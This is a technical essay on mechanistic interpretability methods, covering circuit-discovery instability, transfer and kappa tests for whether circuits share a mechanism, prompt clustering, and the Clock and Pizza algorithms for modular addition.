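Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider the pragmatic view that uniqueness doesn't matter if the explanations predict well. This seems right for the 85 XOR circuits on ordinary inputs, because XOR has only four and the circuits agree on all of them. But circuits for a language model that agree on a sample of prompts may disagree on untested ones.

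### Variation that comes from the search

Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a later study by three of the same researchers, distinguishes it from instability, which better methods or more data might reduce. The researchers measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. When they used EAP's quick approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

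They then drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and ran the search on each. The average Jaccard similarity between two of the resulting circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.561. Circuits were more stable when the prompts were paraphrased, with an average similarity of 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity under this kind of resampling is above 0.8.

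Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in K steps and measures the slope of the output metric at each step. Let a_k be the activity on an edge at step k and s_k the slope there. The EAP-IG score is the total change in activity times the average slope:

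(a_K − a_0) · (s_0 + … + s_(K−1)) / K

Their own method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies each slope by the change in activity that happened during that step:

s_0 · (a_1 − a_0) + … + s_(K−1) · (a_K − a_(K−1))

Suppose the activity on edge P goes from 0 to 9 to 10 in two steps, with slopes of 0.1 and then 1. On edge Q it goes from 0 to 5 to 10, with a slope of 0.3 in both steps. EAP-IG gives P a score of 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 and Q a score of 3. CEAP gives P a score of 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.9 and Q a score of 3. If the slopes hold throughout each step and the two edges contribute separately to a sum, patching P changes the output by 1.9 and patching Q changes it by 3, so EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks the branches of such a sum correctly and that EAP-IG does not always do so.

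They tested CEAP on four models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts from each task. They searched separately within each sentence template, because different templates activated different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. So some of the variation between EAP-IG circuits came from the scoring rule rather than the network.

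A search that finds the same circuit on every run does not prove that the circuit is unique. When two edges are interchangeable, ACDC with a fixed order of removal always keeps the same one.

### One copying task, 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task the same and changes only the words. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the four bands range from rare to common in the model's training data. The fifth condition is a control that mixes the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers matched the bands for word length, then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used three fresh samples of prompts per condition for each model,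 which produced 75 circuits.

In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The 70M model is a poor test case because the full model gets only 30–67% of the copying right. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits while keeping the rest of the model left an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

The first results suggested that rare words have their own mechanism. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny. In the 1.4B model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Rare-word circuits were also larger in the four bigger models, and they transferred better. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands right, while circuits from the more common bands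 got 71.7% of the rarer prompts right.

The researchers then tested whether the edges peculiar to one band do anything peculiar to that band. They started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, added the edges found for only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition's prompts:

transfer efficiency = average rise on the other conditions / rise on the edges' own condition

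An efficiency near 100% means the added edges help across all conditions, and one near 0% means they help only on the prompts they came from. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the 70M model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

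Within one band of the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three samples, yet a circuit from one sample performed just as well on another sample's prompts. Most of the edges found for only one band seem to be chance results of the search, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one of the three samples. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

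A small but statistically significant advantage on the home band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, remained in every model. The researchers attribute it to resampling because it vanishes under zero ablation. That evidence is limited, because zero ablation leaves the circuits in the three largest models hardly working, so no advantage could show up in them. Under mean ablation, which keeps the circuits working, the advantage was as large as 6.9 points, but too noisy to be statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialized.

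The study also includes a test that doesn't depend on circuits, called an interchange intervention. The researchers copied the activity at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, then checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's target. In models larger than 70M, it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which in the 160M and 410M models was the last one, where activity almost determines the output. The swaps show that the models encode the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they leave open whether the models find it in the same way.

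The edges shared by all conditions are better evidence about that. They connect a disproportionate number of the heads that other researchers had linked to copying, including induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. In the 1.4B model, the shared core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer.

Frequency did make one difference, in when the models' answers settled. This happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common ones. Someone who includes timing in the description of M could reasonably say that the mechanism is not quite the same.

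A finding of no difference means little unless the method can detect a difference that exists. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network must copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the upper three of their four layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only recall. The researchers then ran their usual procedure on these six:

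| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they occupy separate parts of a network, but it might miss two that share most of their parts.

A replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, found transfer efficiencies of 94–99%. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference in the copying study is probably not a general effect of rarity.

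### Keeping whole components or single edges

All of these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many earlier studies used source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 50 later components and the search selected one of those edges. Edge-level evaluation ablates the other 49, while source-level evaluation keeps them.

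Accuracy can differ greatly between edge-level and source-level evaluation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* evaluated the edges common to all five conditions both ways. In the 1.4B model, their accuracy was 12% at the edge level and 85 points higher at the source level. The smallest gap was 22 points, in the 70M model.

Source-level evaluation therefore hides functional differences between circuits that connect the same heads with different edges. These circuits are almost identical at the source level, so they will perform alike whether or not their selected edges have the same function.

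### Agreement on individual examples

Mahale's evidence that IOI circuits from different specifications do not compute the same thing is Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two sets of verdicts agree beyond chance. Here each circuit has a verdict of right or wrong on each example, and

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of examples on which the two circuits are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. For circuits with accuracies a and b, p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. These are four invented cases with 100 examples each:

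| Accuracy of each circuit | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 42 | 9 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| 70% | 65 | 10 | 25 | 90% | 58% | 0.76 |
| 95% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 95% | 92 | 6 | 2 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |

Circuits that agree on 90% of examples can thus have a kappa of 0.76 or of −0.05, depending on how accurate they are. When both are nearly always right, kappa depends on a few errors. For two circuits with 95% accuracy on 100 examples, kappa is −0.05 if they share no errors and 0.37 if they share two. If both circuits are always right, kappa is undefined because the formula gives 0/0.

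Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples (kappa = 0.015), about what chance would give for two circuits that are each right 72% of the time. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the specifications are not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow from the first. The full GPT-2 small model gets over 99% of ordinary IOI sentences right, so nearly all of a circuit's errors come from cutting away the rest of the network. If two circuits carried out the same procedure but lacked different supporting edges, they could fail on different sentences, and kappa would then be near 0. A low kappa does show that neither circuit can replace the other on a particular sentence, which matters when using a circuit to predict a single output.

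*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports low kappa values, in an appendix, so the two studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions. In models larger than 70M, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but kappa was 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to 0 for circuits from the same band.

Circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands, which is strange. This is possibly because the same-band circuits came from different samples, each with fresh prompts. If the analysis matched prompts by their position in each sample, it would have compared verdicts on unrelated prompts, and kappa would be about 0 regardless of how the circuits behaved.

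The same thing could have happened in Mahale's study, which reused the other study's agreement measures. Its random seed selects the prompts, and Mahale does not state whether both circuits in a pair ran on the same ones. With five seeds and two prompt forms, only about one pair in ten shares both seed and form. If kappa were 0.15 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, the average would be about 0.015, the published figure. The match may be a coincidence. Recomputing kappa only for circuits that ran on identical prompts would settle whether the same thing happened.

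### What else could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | ACDC, with EAP-IG as a check | Six variants of edge attribution |
| What varies between circuits | Word frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices at once |
| Edges per circuit | About 850–4,000 above 70M | 10–10,000 |
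| Circuit accuracy | About 80–97% above 70M | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | Copying, subject–verb agreement | IOI |

Mahale tested whether circuit size explains the low kappa. A third of the circuits have only ten edges. Circuits that small were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so we can't learn much from them about how GPT-2 small does the task. But kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, so these tiny circuits don't fully explain why it is low.

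The researchers who studied copying only partly tested whether the choice of search method matters. When they repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, they got quite different edges from ACDC's (a Jaccard similarity of 0.28–0.60) and again found little advantage on the home band, at most 4.6 points. They did not check whether an ACDC circuit and an EAP-IG circuit fail on the same prompts. Unlike Mahale, they also did not compare circuits found with different kinds of ablation, which may explain different behaviors.

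Neither study separates the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Copying may allow fewer alternatives than IOI, where GPT-2 small has backup heads. Mahale's planned replication on Pythia-160m keeps IOI and changes the model. If kappa stays near 0, the choice of GPT-2 small becomes a less likely explanation, while the task and the range of settings remain possible ones.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Transfer efficiency measures average accuracy, whereas kappa depends on which examples each circuit gets wrong. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts in every band, with no errors in common, would pass any transfer test and still have a kappa of −0.05. The transfer result is the relevant one for forecasting how often a network will succeed on a class of inputs.

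### An order of tests

A researcher who finds two different circuits for one behavior can start with the cheapest explanations and move on only if they fail:

1. **Repeat the search.** Run it several times on fresh samples from the same condition. A low overlap between conditions is evidence of a difference only if it is lower than the overlap between repeats.
2. **Check the circuits.** Evaluate each one at the edge level on its own condition, discard those that can't do the task, and compare circuits of similar size.
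3. **Exchange the inputs.** Run each circuit on the other condition's prompts, and add its distinctive edges to the shared core. Edges that help only on their own condition suggest a different computation.
4. **Compare individual verdicts.** Use identical prompts for both circuits and report all the counts along with kappa. Repeats from one condition, run on those same prompts, show how low kappa falls through search noise alone.
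5. **Exchange the activity.** Swap internal activity between conditions, at a layer early enough that the answer is not yet settled.
6. **Try a known difference.** Run the same procedure on a network with two known mechanisms, to find out whether it would have detected them.

Two circuits can pass all of these tests and still be separate routes to the same answer that the network uses at the same time. To check for this, a researcher can ablate each circuit's distinctive edges separately, then ablate both sets together. If the behavior survives the separate ablations but not the combined one, the network probably has two routes that can replace each other. In the copying study, ablating any single circuit destroyed the behavior, so the edges outside that circuit did not contain a complete second route.

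## Checking whether one behavior is produced by several mechanisms

Comparing two circuits for a behavior requires finding both, but standard search methods return only one per dataset. Researchers usually name that circuit after the task, as in "the IOI circuit", although people defined which sentences count as IOI, and their definition may not match a distinction in the network.

Averaging edge scores over a dataset can hide a second mechanism. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge P and half on edge Q, and each edge scores 1 on its own half and 0 on the other. Both edges average 0.5. If most other edges average close to 0, the search keeps P and Q, and the circuit works on every prompt. But if only a tenth of the prompts depend on Q, its average is 0.1, which may be too low for the search to keep it. Without Q, the circuit fails on those prompts, yet its average faithfulness is still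 about 0.9, and researchers generally accept anything above 0.8.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing tasks. One task was addition. Another was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. They searched for circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 600 prompts from each task and on an equal mixture of the two, also 600 prompts. Each time they kept the top 5% of edges, then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

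| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than a network with everything ablated, so the two tasks need different edges. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single mechanism.

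The circuit seems to contain two separate mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The search had plenty of room to include both mechanisms, because 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

A circuit found on a mixture of tasks can be faithful on a task that supplies less than half of the examples. When IOI sentences made up 30% of a mixture for GPT-2 small, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone. But a circuit found on a mixture doesn't always cover every task in it. When Rai and colleagues replaced EAP-IG with the cruder EAP, the circuit found on the addition and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

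### 136 pairs of variants

Addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, so the more important question is whether a model can use several mechanisms for a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. The variants change the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, but not the task itself. For example, one IOI variant replaces "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

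They then took pairs of variants that differ in one respect, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on the other. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j,

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, j) − f(C_i, j)

where f(C, j) is the faithfulness of circuit C on variant j. The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, they drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, measured the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, and each pair uses the larger of its two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

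Across three models, this gave 136 usable pairs:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures came from changing the position of the answer. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one box. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on prompts about the last box has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, while the circuit found on prompts about the first box scores only 0.27 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full table gives 0.80.) The last-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box prompts, so it transfers to them even though the first-box circuit doesn't transfer to last-box prompts.

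### How the threshold changes the count

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms. These are the shortfalls, in percentage points:

| Pair | Model | Larger shortfall | Smaller shortfall | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last box | Llama | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| Names and letters (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
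| Third and last box | Qwen | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Names and letters (IOI) | Llama | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Names and letters (IOI) | Qwen | 26.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Three people and added filler (IOI) | Llama | 24.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Fourth and last box | Qwen | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

If a failure also had to exceed 10 points in both directions, four pairs would remain. A minimum of 15 points would leave one, and a minimum of 20 would leave none.

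A difference above the noise floor is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts, but it can still be small. In the addition experiments, where the floors are 1 to 3 points, no shortfall is bigger than about 3 points, and every circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behavior on every variant tested. Two pairs still count as failing in one direction. I would hesitate to treat such a failure as evidence of a second mechanism when the circuit recovers 90% of the behavior.

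The rule can also undercount, because it treats any score above that of the variant's own circuit as a success. Qwen's two-object circuit falls 38 points short on eight-object lists, while its eight-object circuit scores 1.98 on two-object lists, almost twice the full model's effect. The rule counts this as one-way transfer. Wu and colleagues instead measure the distance from a perfect score, |1 − f|, and by that measure transfer fails in both directions. But they warn that f can become extreme when the full model's effect is close to zero. This may partly explain the 1.98, since Qwen gets only 68% of the two-object prompts right.

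These results are all for circuits with 5% of the edges, and the outcome can depend on circuit size. With 100% of the edges, every circuit is the full network, so every transfer succeeds and the test can never detect a second mechanism. With very few edges, a circuit may fail even on its own variant. Researchers should report transfer results over a range of sizes and minimum shortfalls, because a split that appears at only one setting is weak evidence.

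### What one-way transfer means

Most of the 136 pairs transfer in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest this happens because one mechanism contains the other or because the two partly overlap.

Suppose last-box prompts need parts A, B and C, while first-box prompts need only A and B. The last-box mechanism then contains the first-box mechanism, so the last-box circuit works on both kinds of prompt, while the first-box circuit fails on last-box prompts because it lacks C. If first-box prompts also use a part D, which helps but isn't essential, neither mechanism contains the other. The transfer results still look the same, because the last-box circuit works reasonably well on first-box prompts even though it lacks D.

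Counting shared edges doesn't distinguish these cases. Both circuits have the same number of edges by construction, so neither can contain the other unless they are identical. The median Jaccard similarity is 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, while circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts have a similarity of 0.58. A better test is to ablate D in the full network on first-box prompts. If D is only a surplus edge that the search happened to include, the output should hardly change.

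Some one-way results may instead arise because the search found a better circuit on one variant than on the other. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on IOI sentences that name the subject first scores 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the circuit found on that mixture scores 0.73. The noise floor doesn't include this variation in the search, because it is computed by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed.

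If containment is the right explanation, prompts about the last box use everything that prompts about the first box need. Success on the last box is then some evidence about the first, but success on the first box is no evidence about part C.

### Grouping prompts before the search

So far the researcher has had to guess which variants might differ. Rai and colleagues propose adding a step before the search that groups prompts by how the network processes them:

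1. Compute every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts.
4. Find one circuit for each cluster with an ordinary search method.

The clustering never uses the task labels. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models still contained prompts from only one task.

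Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. But the circuits found on those clusters succeeded on clearly different sets of inputs in only four of the seven cases, with a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random groups of the same sizes also showed a separation in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

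The number of groups is also uncertain. On IOI prompts in Qwen, four clustering methods found three, five, six and seven groups, though all used the same rule for choosing the number. On the smaller within-task datasets, that rule produced far too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match how many variants they had written, which a researcher with an unlabeled dataset couldn't do.

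Attribution scores are approximations, and prompts could have similar scores because they have similar wording. Each cluster of prompts is therefore treated as a hypothesis that those prompts share a mechanism. The hypothesis gains support if the cluster's circuit works on new prompts of the same kind and fails on other kinds, and if random groups of prompts don't produce the same pattern.

### Families of IOI circuits

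In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. For each attention head among them, they remove contributions from earlier components, largest first, until the head stops attending to a given token. They call the removed contributions signals and use them as the circuit's edges, then repeat the process for the earlier heads.

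They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, using 15 wordings and both name orders, and clustered the circuits for the prompts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on whether the sentence begins "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, neither wording nor name order separated them cleanly. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small, using features from sparse autoencoders.

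The two families in GPT-2 small share many heads. One shared head, a Name Mover Head in layer 9, copies the right name in both families but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal would lead to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues regard these descriptions as suggestive, because language models both wrote and graded them.

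Whether this is one mechanism or two depends partly on the level of detail. Franco and colleagues found the families harder to separate when they compared only the heads and MLP blocks in each circuit than when they compared the signals on each edge. Structural differences alone are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since the rare-word and common-word circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had different edges but performed the same function.

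The transfer study tests whether the same split makes a functional difference. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences with the right name first scores 0.52 on sentences with that name second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. In the reverse direction, the transferred circuit scores 0.55, close to the native circuit's 0.59. Ablating edges directly, without the gradient approximation, gave the same one-way pattern. Name order therefore seems to make a functional difference, but these results fit one mechanism containing the other, or the two partly overlapping, better than two unrelated mechanisms.

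Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split on subject–verb agreement. Single-prompt circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic, since many phrasings could share a circuit, but they point out that nobody has a principled way to tell which ones do.

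### Several mechanisms on one prompt

Grouping prompts assumes that the model uses one mechanism on each prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that language models combine three mechanisms when they retrieve an item from a list. Suppose the prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" by looking in the fourth position (the positional mechanism), by looking for the item paired with Tim (the lexical mechanism), or by following a direct pointer to the word "tea" (the reflexive mechanism).

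All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second prompt in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer to the original prompt, they copied in the activity from the last token of the second prompt. The positional mechanism should then produce "jam", which is second in the original list. The lexical mechanism should produce "ale", which the original pairs with Ann, and the reflexive mechanism should produce "pie".

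In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref depend on position. The formula's predictions of the model's output after such swaps scored 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the items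 as equally likely.

A clustering method might divide these prompts into "beginning", "middle" and "end" groups, even though all three groups involve the same mechanisms and differ only in how much each one contributes. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put long stretches of irrelevant text between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. Weights learned from compact lists may therefore predict behavior on long documents poorly.

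### Assigning a new input to a group

If a researcher attributes a behavior to several mechanisms, they have to decide which one applies to a new input before they can predict the output. That decision can't depend on the output, or the prediction is circular.

The grouping methods above don't meet this requirement as they stand. Franco and colleagues trace only prompts that the model answers correctly, starting from the right answer's logit, so an input that the model gets wrong would have no family. Rai and colleagues calculate attribution scores from the network's output, and list assigning new examples to clusters as an open problem. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) divides inputs among several simple causal models, giving each model the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. This method also requires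 experiments on the inputs being divided, and the groups change with the chosen level.

In some cases, a rule based on the prompt would predict which mechanism the model will use. The order of the names in an IOI sentence and the position of an item in a list are both known before the model runs. But researchers have to establish the rule separately for each model, since name order separates the circuits in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M. Where no such rule is known, as for Gemma-2 2B, a classifier that uses early-layer activity might work, if researchers test it on inputs not used to form the groups.

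Mistakes in assigning inputs to groups can matter more than failures within a group. Suppose a network fails on 0.5% of inputs in group A and 20% in group B. If 5% of the inputs assigned to A really belong to B, the failure rate among inputs labeled A is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.5%, three times the 0.5% the researcher would have forecast. An unfamiliar input might belong to neither group, but a standard clustering method would still assign it to the nearest one. The assignment rule therefore needs a way to leave an input unassigned, in which case the tests support no forecast for it.

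## Comparing networks by algorithm or by implementation

Separately trained networks may not have matching parts, so we can't compare their mechanisms head by head. Two networks can carry out the same steps with different parts, or reach the same outputs by different steps. In either case, whether they share a mechanism depends on the level at which we compare them.

### Levels and kinds of equivalence

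The neuroscientist David Marr set out the three standard levels for describing a system in the 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and which steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. A shopper with a pencil computes the same total using different parts, perhaps by the same column-by-column procedure. Researchers who study neural networks usually treat the neurons, attention heads and weights as the implementation and ignore the chips that run them.

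The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also take the same steps. Pylyshyn added that we can't compare steps until we have settled which operations are basic. For example, a machine that multiplies 6 by 4 directly and one that adds 6 four times take different steps, unless we treat multiplication as a single step.

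Testing outputs can establish weak equivalence, but only on the tested inputs. The copying network and the remainder network were weakly equivalent on inputs 0 to 7. To predict what a network will do with 8, we need something closer to strong equivalence.

### Whether multiple realization is an artifact

Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases where different physical arrangements produce the same higher-level state or process. Hilary Putnam popularized the idea in the 1960s by suggesting that humans and octopuses could both feel pain or hunger despite very different nervous systems. If so, psychologists can generalize across species without first knowing how each nervous system produces these states, although Jaegwon Kim doubted that states produced in such different ways support generalizations at all.

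William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the appearance of multiple realization often comes from describing minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count a human and an octopus as both hungry, ignoring how differently they look for food, but then compare their brains by a standard so strict that even two human brains would differ. Neuroscientists instead identify corresponding areas in monkey and human brains, partly by function, and study one brain to learn about the other. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that if we describe minds and brains in comparable detail, the descriptions will match up much more systematically.

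The same mismatch is easy to make with networks. If we describe what they share very coarsely ("both networks add modulo 59") and how they differ very finely ("their weights differ"), any two separately trained networks become an example of multiple realization.

Kenneth Aizawa disputed in 2009 whether the facts about brain mapping support Bechtel and Mundale's conclusion. Lawrence Shapiro's corkscrew example suggests a different reply. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design pull the cork in the same way, so the choice of metal is irrelevant. But a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one both remove corks, and they work differently however carefully we match the level of detail. Bechtel and Mundale could answer that a finer description of the task, such as how much force the user needs, would distinguish the two designs. Something similar happened when researchers compared networks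 that do modular addition.

### The Clock

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Most of these experiments use 59 instead of 12, so 53 + 24 = 77 becomes 77 − 59 = 18. Researchers train a small network on some of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs and test it on the rest.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed an account of how a one-layer transformer does this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure the Clock. With n = 59 and a whole number f called the frequency, it goes as follows:

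1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πfa/n, which is the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a).
2. Add the angles of a and b, using cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b and sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying the coordinates of the resulting point by those of c's point and adding the products.

The score for c, which is its logit, comes to

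cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. In step 2, the network must multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention was fixed, so that it could only add the two inputs together. These networks still learned the task. They place the numbers on a circle too, but then average the two points:

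(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(πf(a − b)/n) · (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n))

Here E_a is the point for a. The equation follows from the identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2) and the matching one for sines.

The average has half the angle that the network needs. It can also point either way along a line. With f = 1, the pairs 10 + 8 and 53 + 24 both have the answer 18, but their half-angles are 18π/59 and 77π/59, which point in opposite directions. So the network has to find the line and ignore the direction. Absolute values do this, and the network's MLP block can compute them easily. Writing t for the half-angle, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which restores the full angle. A similar combination gives approximately sin 2t. Comparing the result with each c then gives

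|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the Pizza, because the points nearest to each answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc.

The Pizza's logits are the Clock's logits multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. With f = 1, the factor is about 0.99 when the inputs differ by 2 and about 0.03 when they differ by 29. At a difference of 29, the two points are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average lies near the center, where all the slices meet.

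Networks normally use several frequencies at once and add up the scores. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. This is what the formulas give for the right answer on three pairs that all sum to 18, if the three frequencies have equal weight:

| Pair | Difference | Clock, f = 1 | Pizza, f = 1 | Clock, three frequencies | Pizza, three frequencies |
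|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 3 | 1.21 |
| 53, 24 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.91 |

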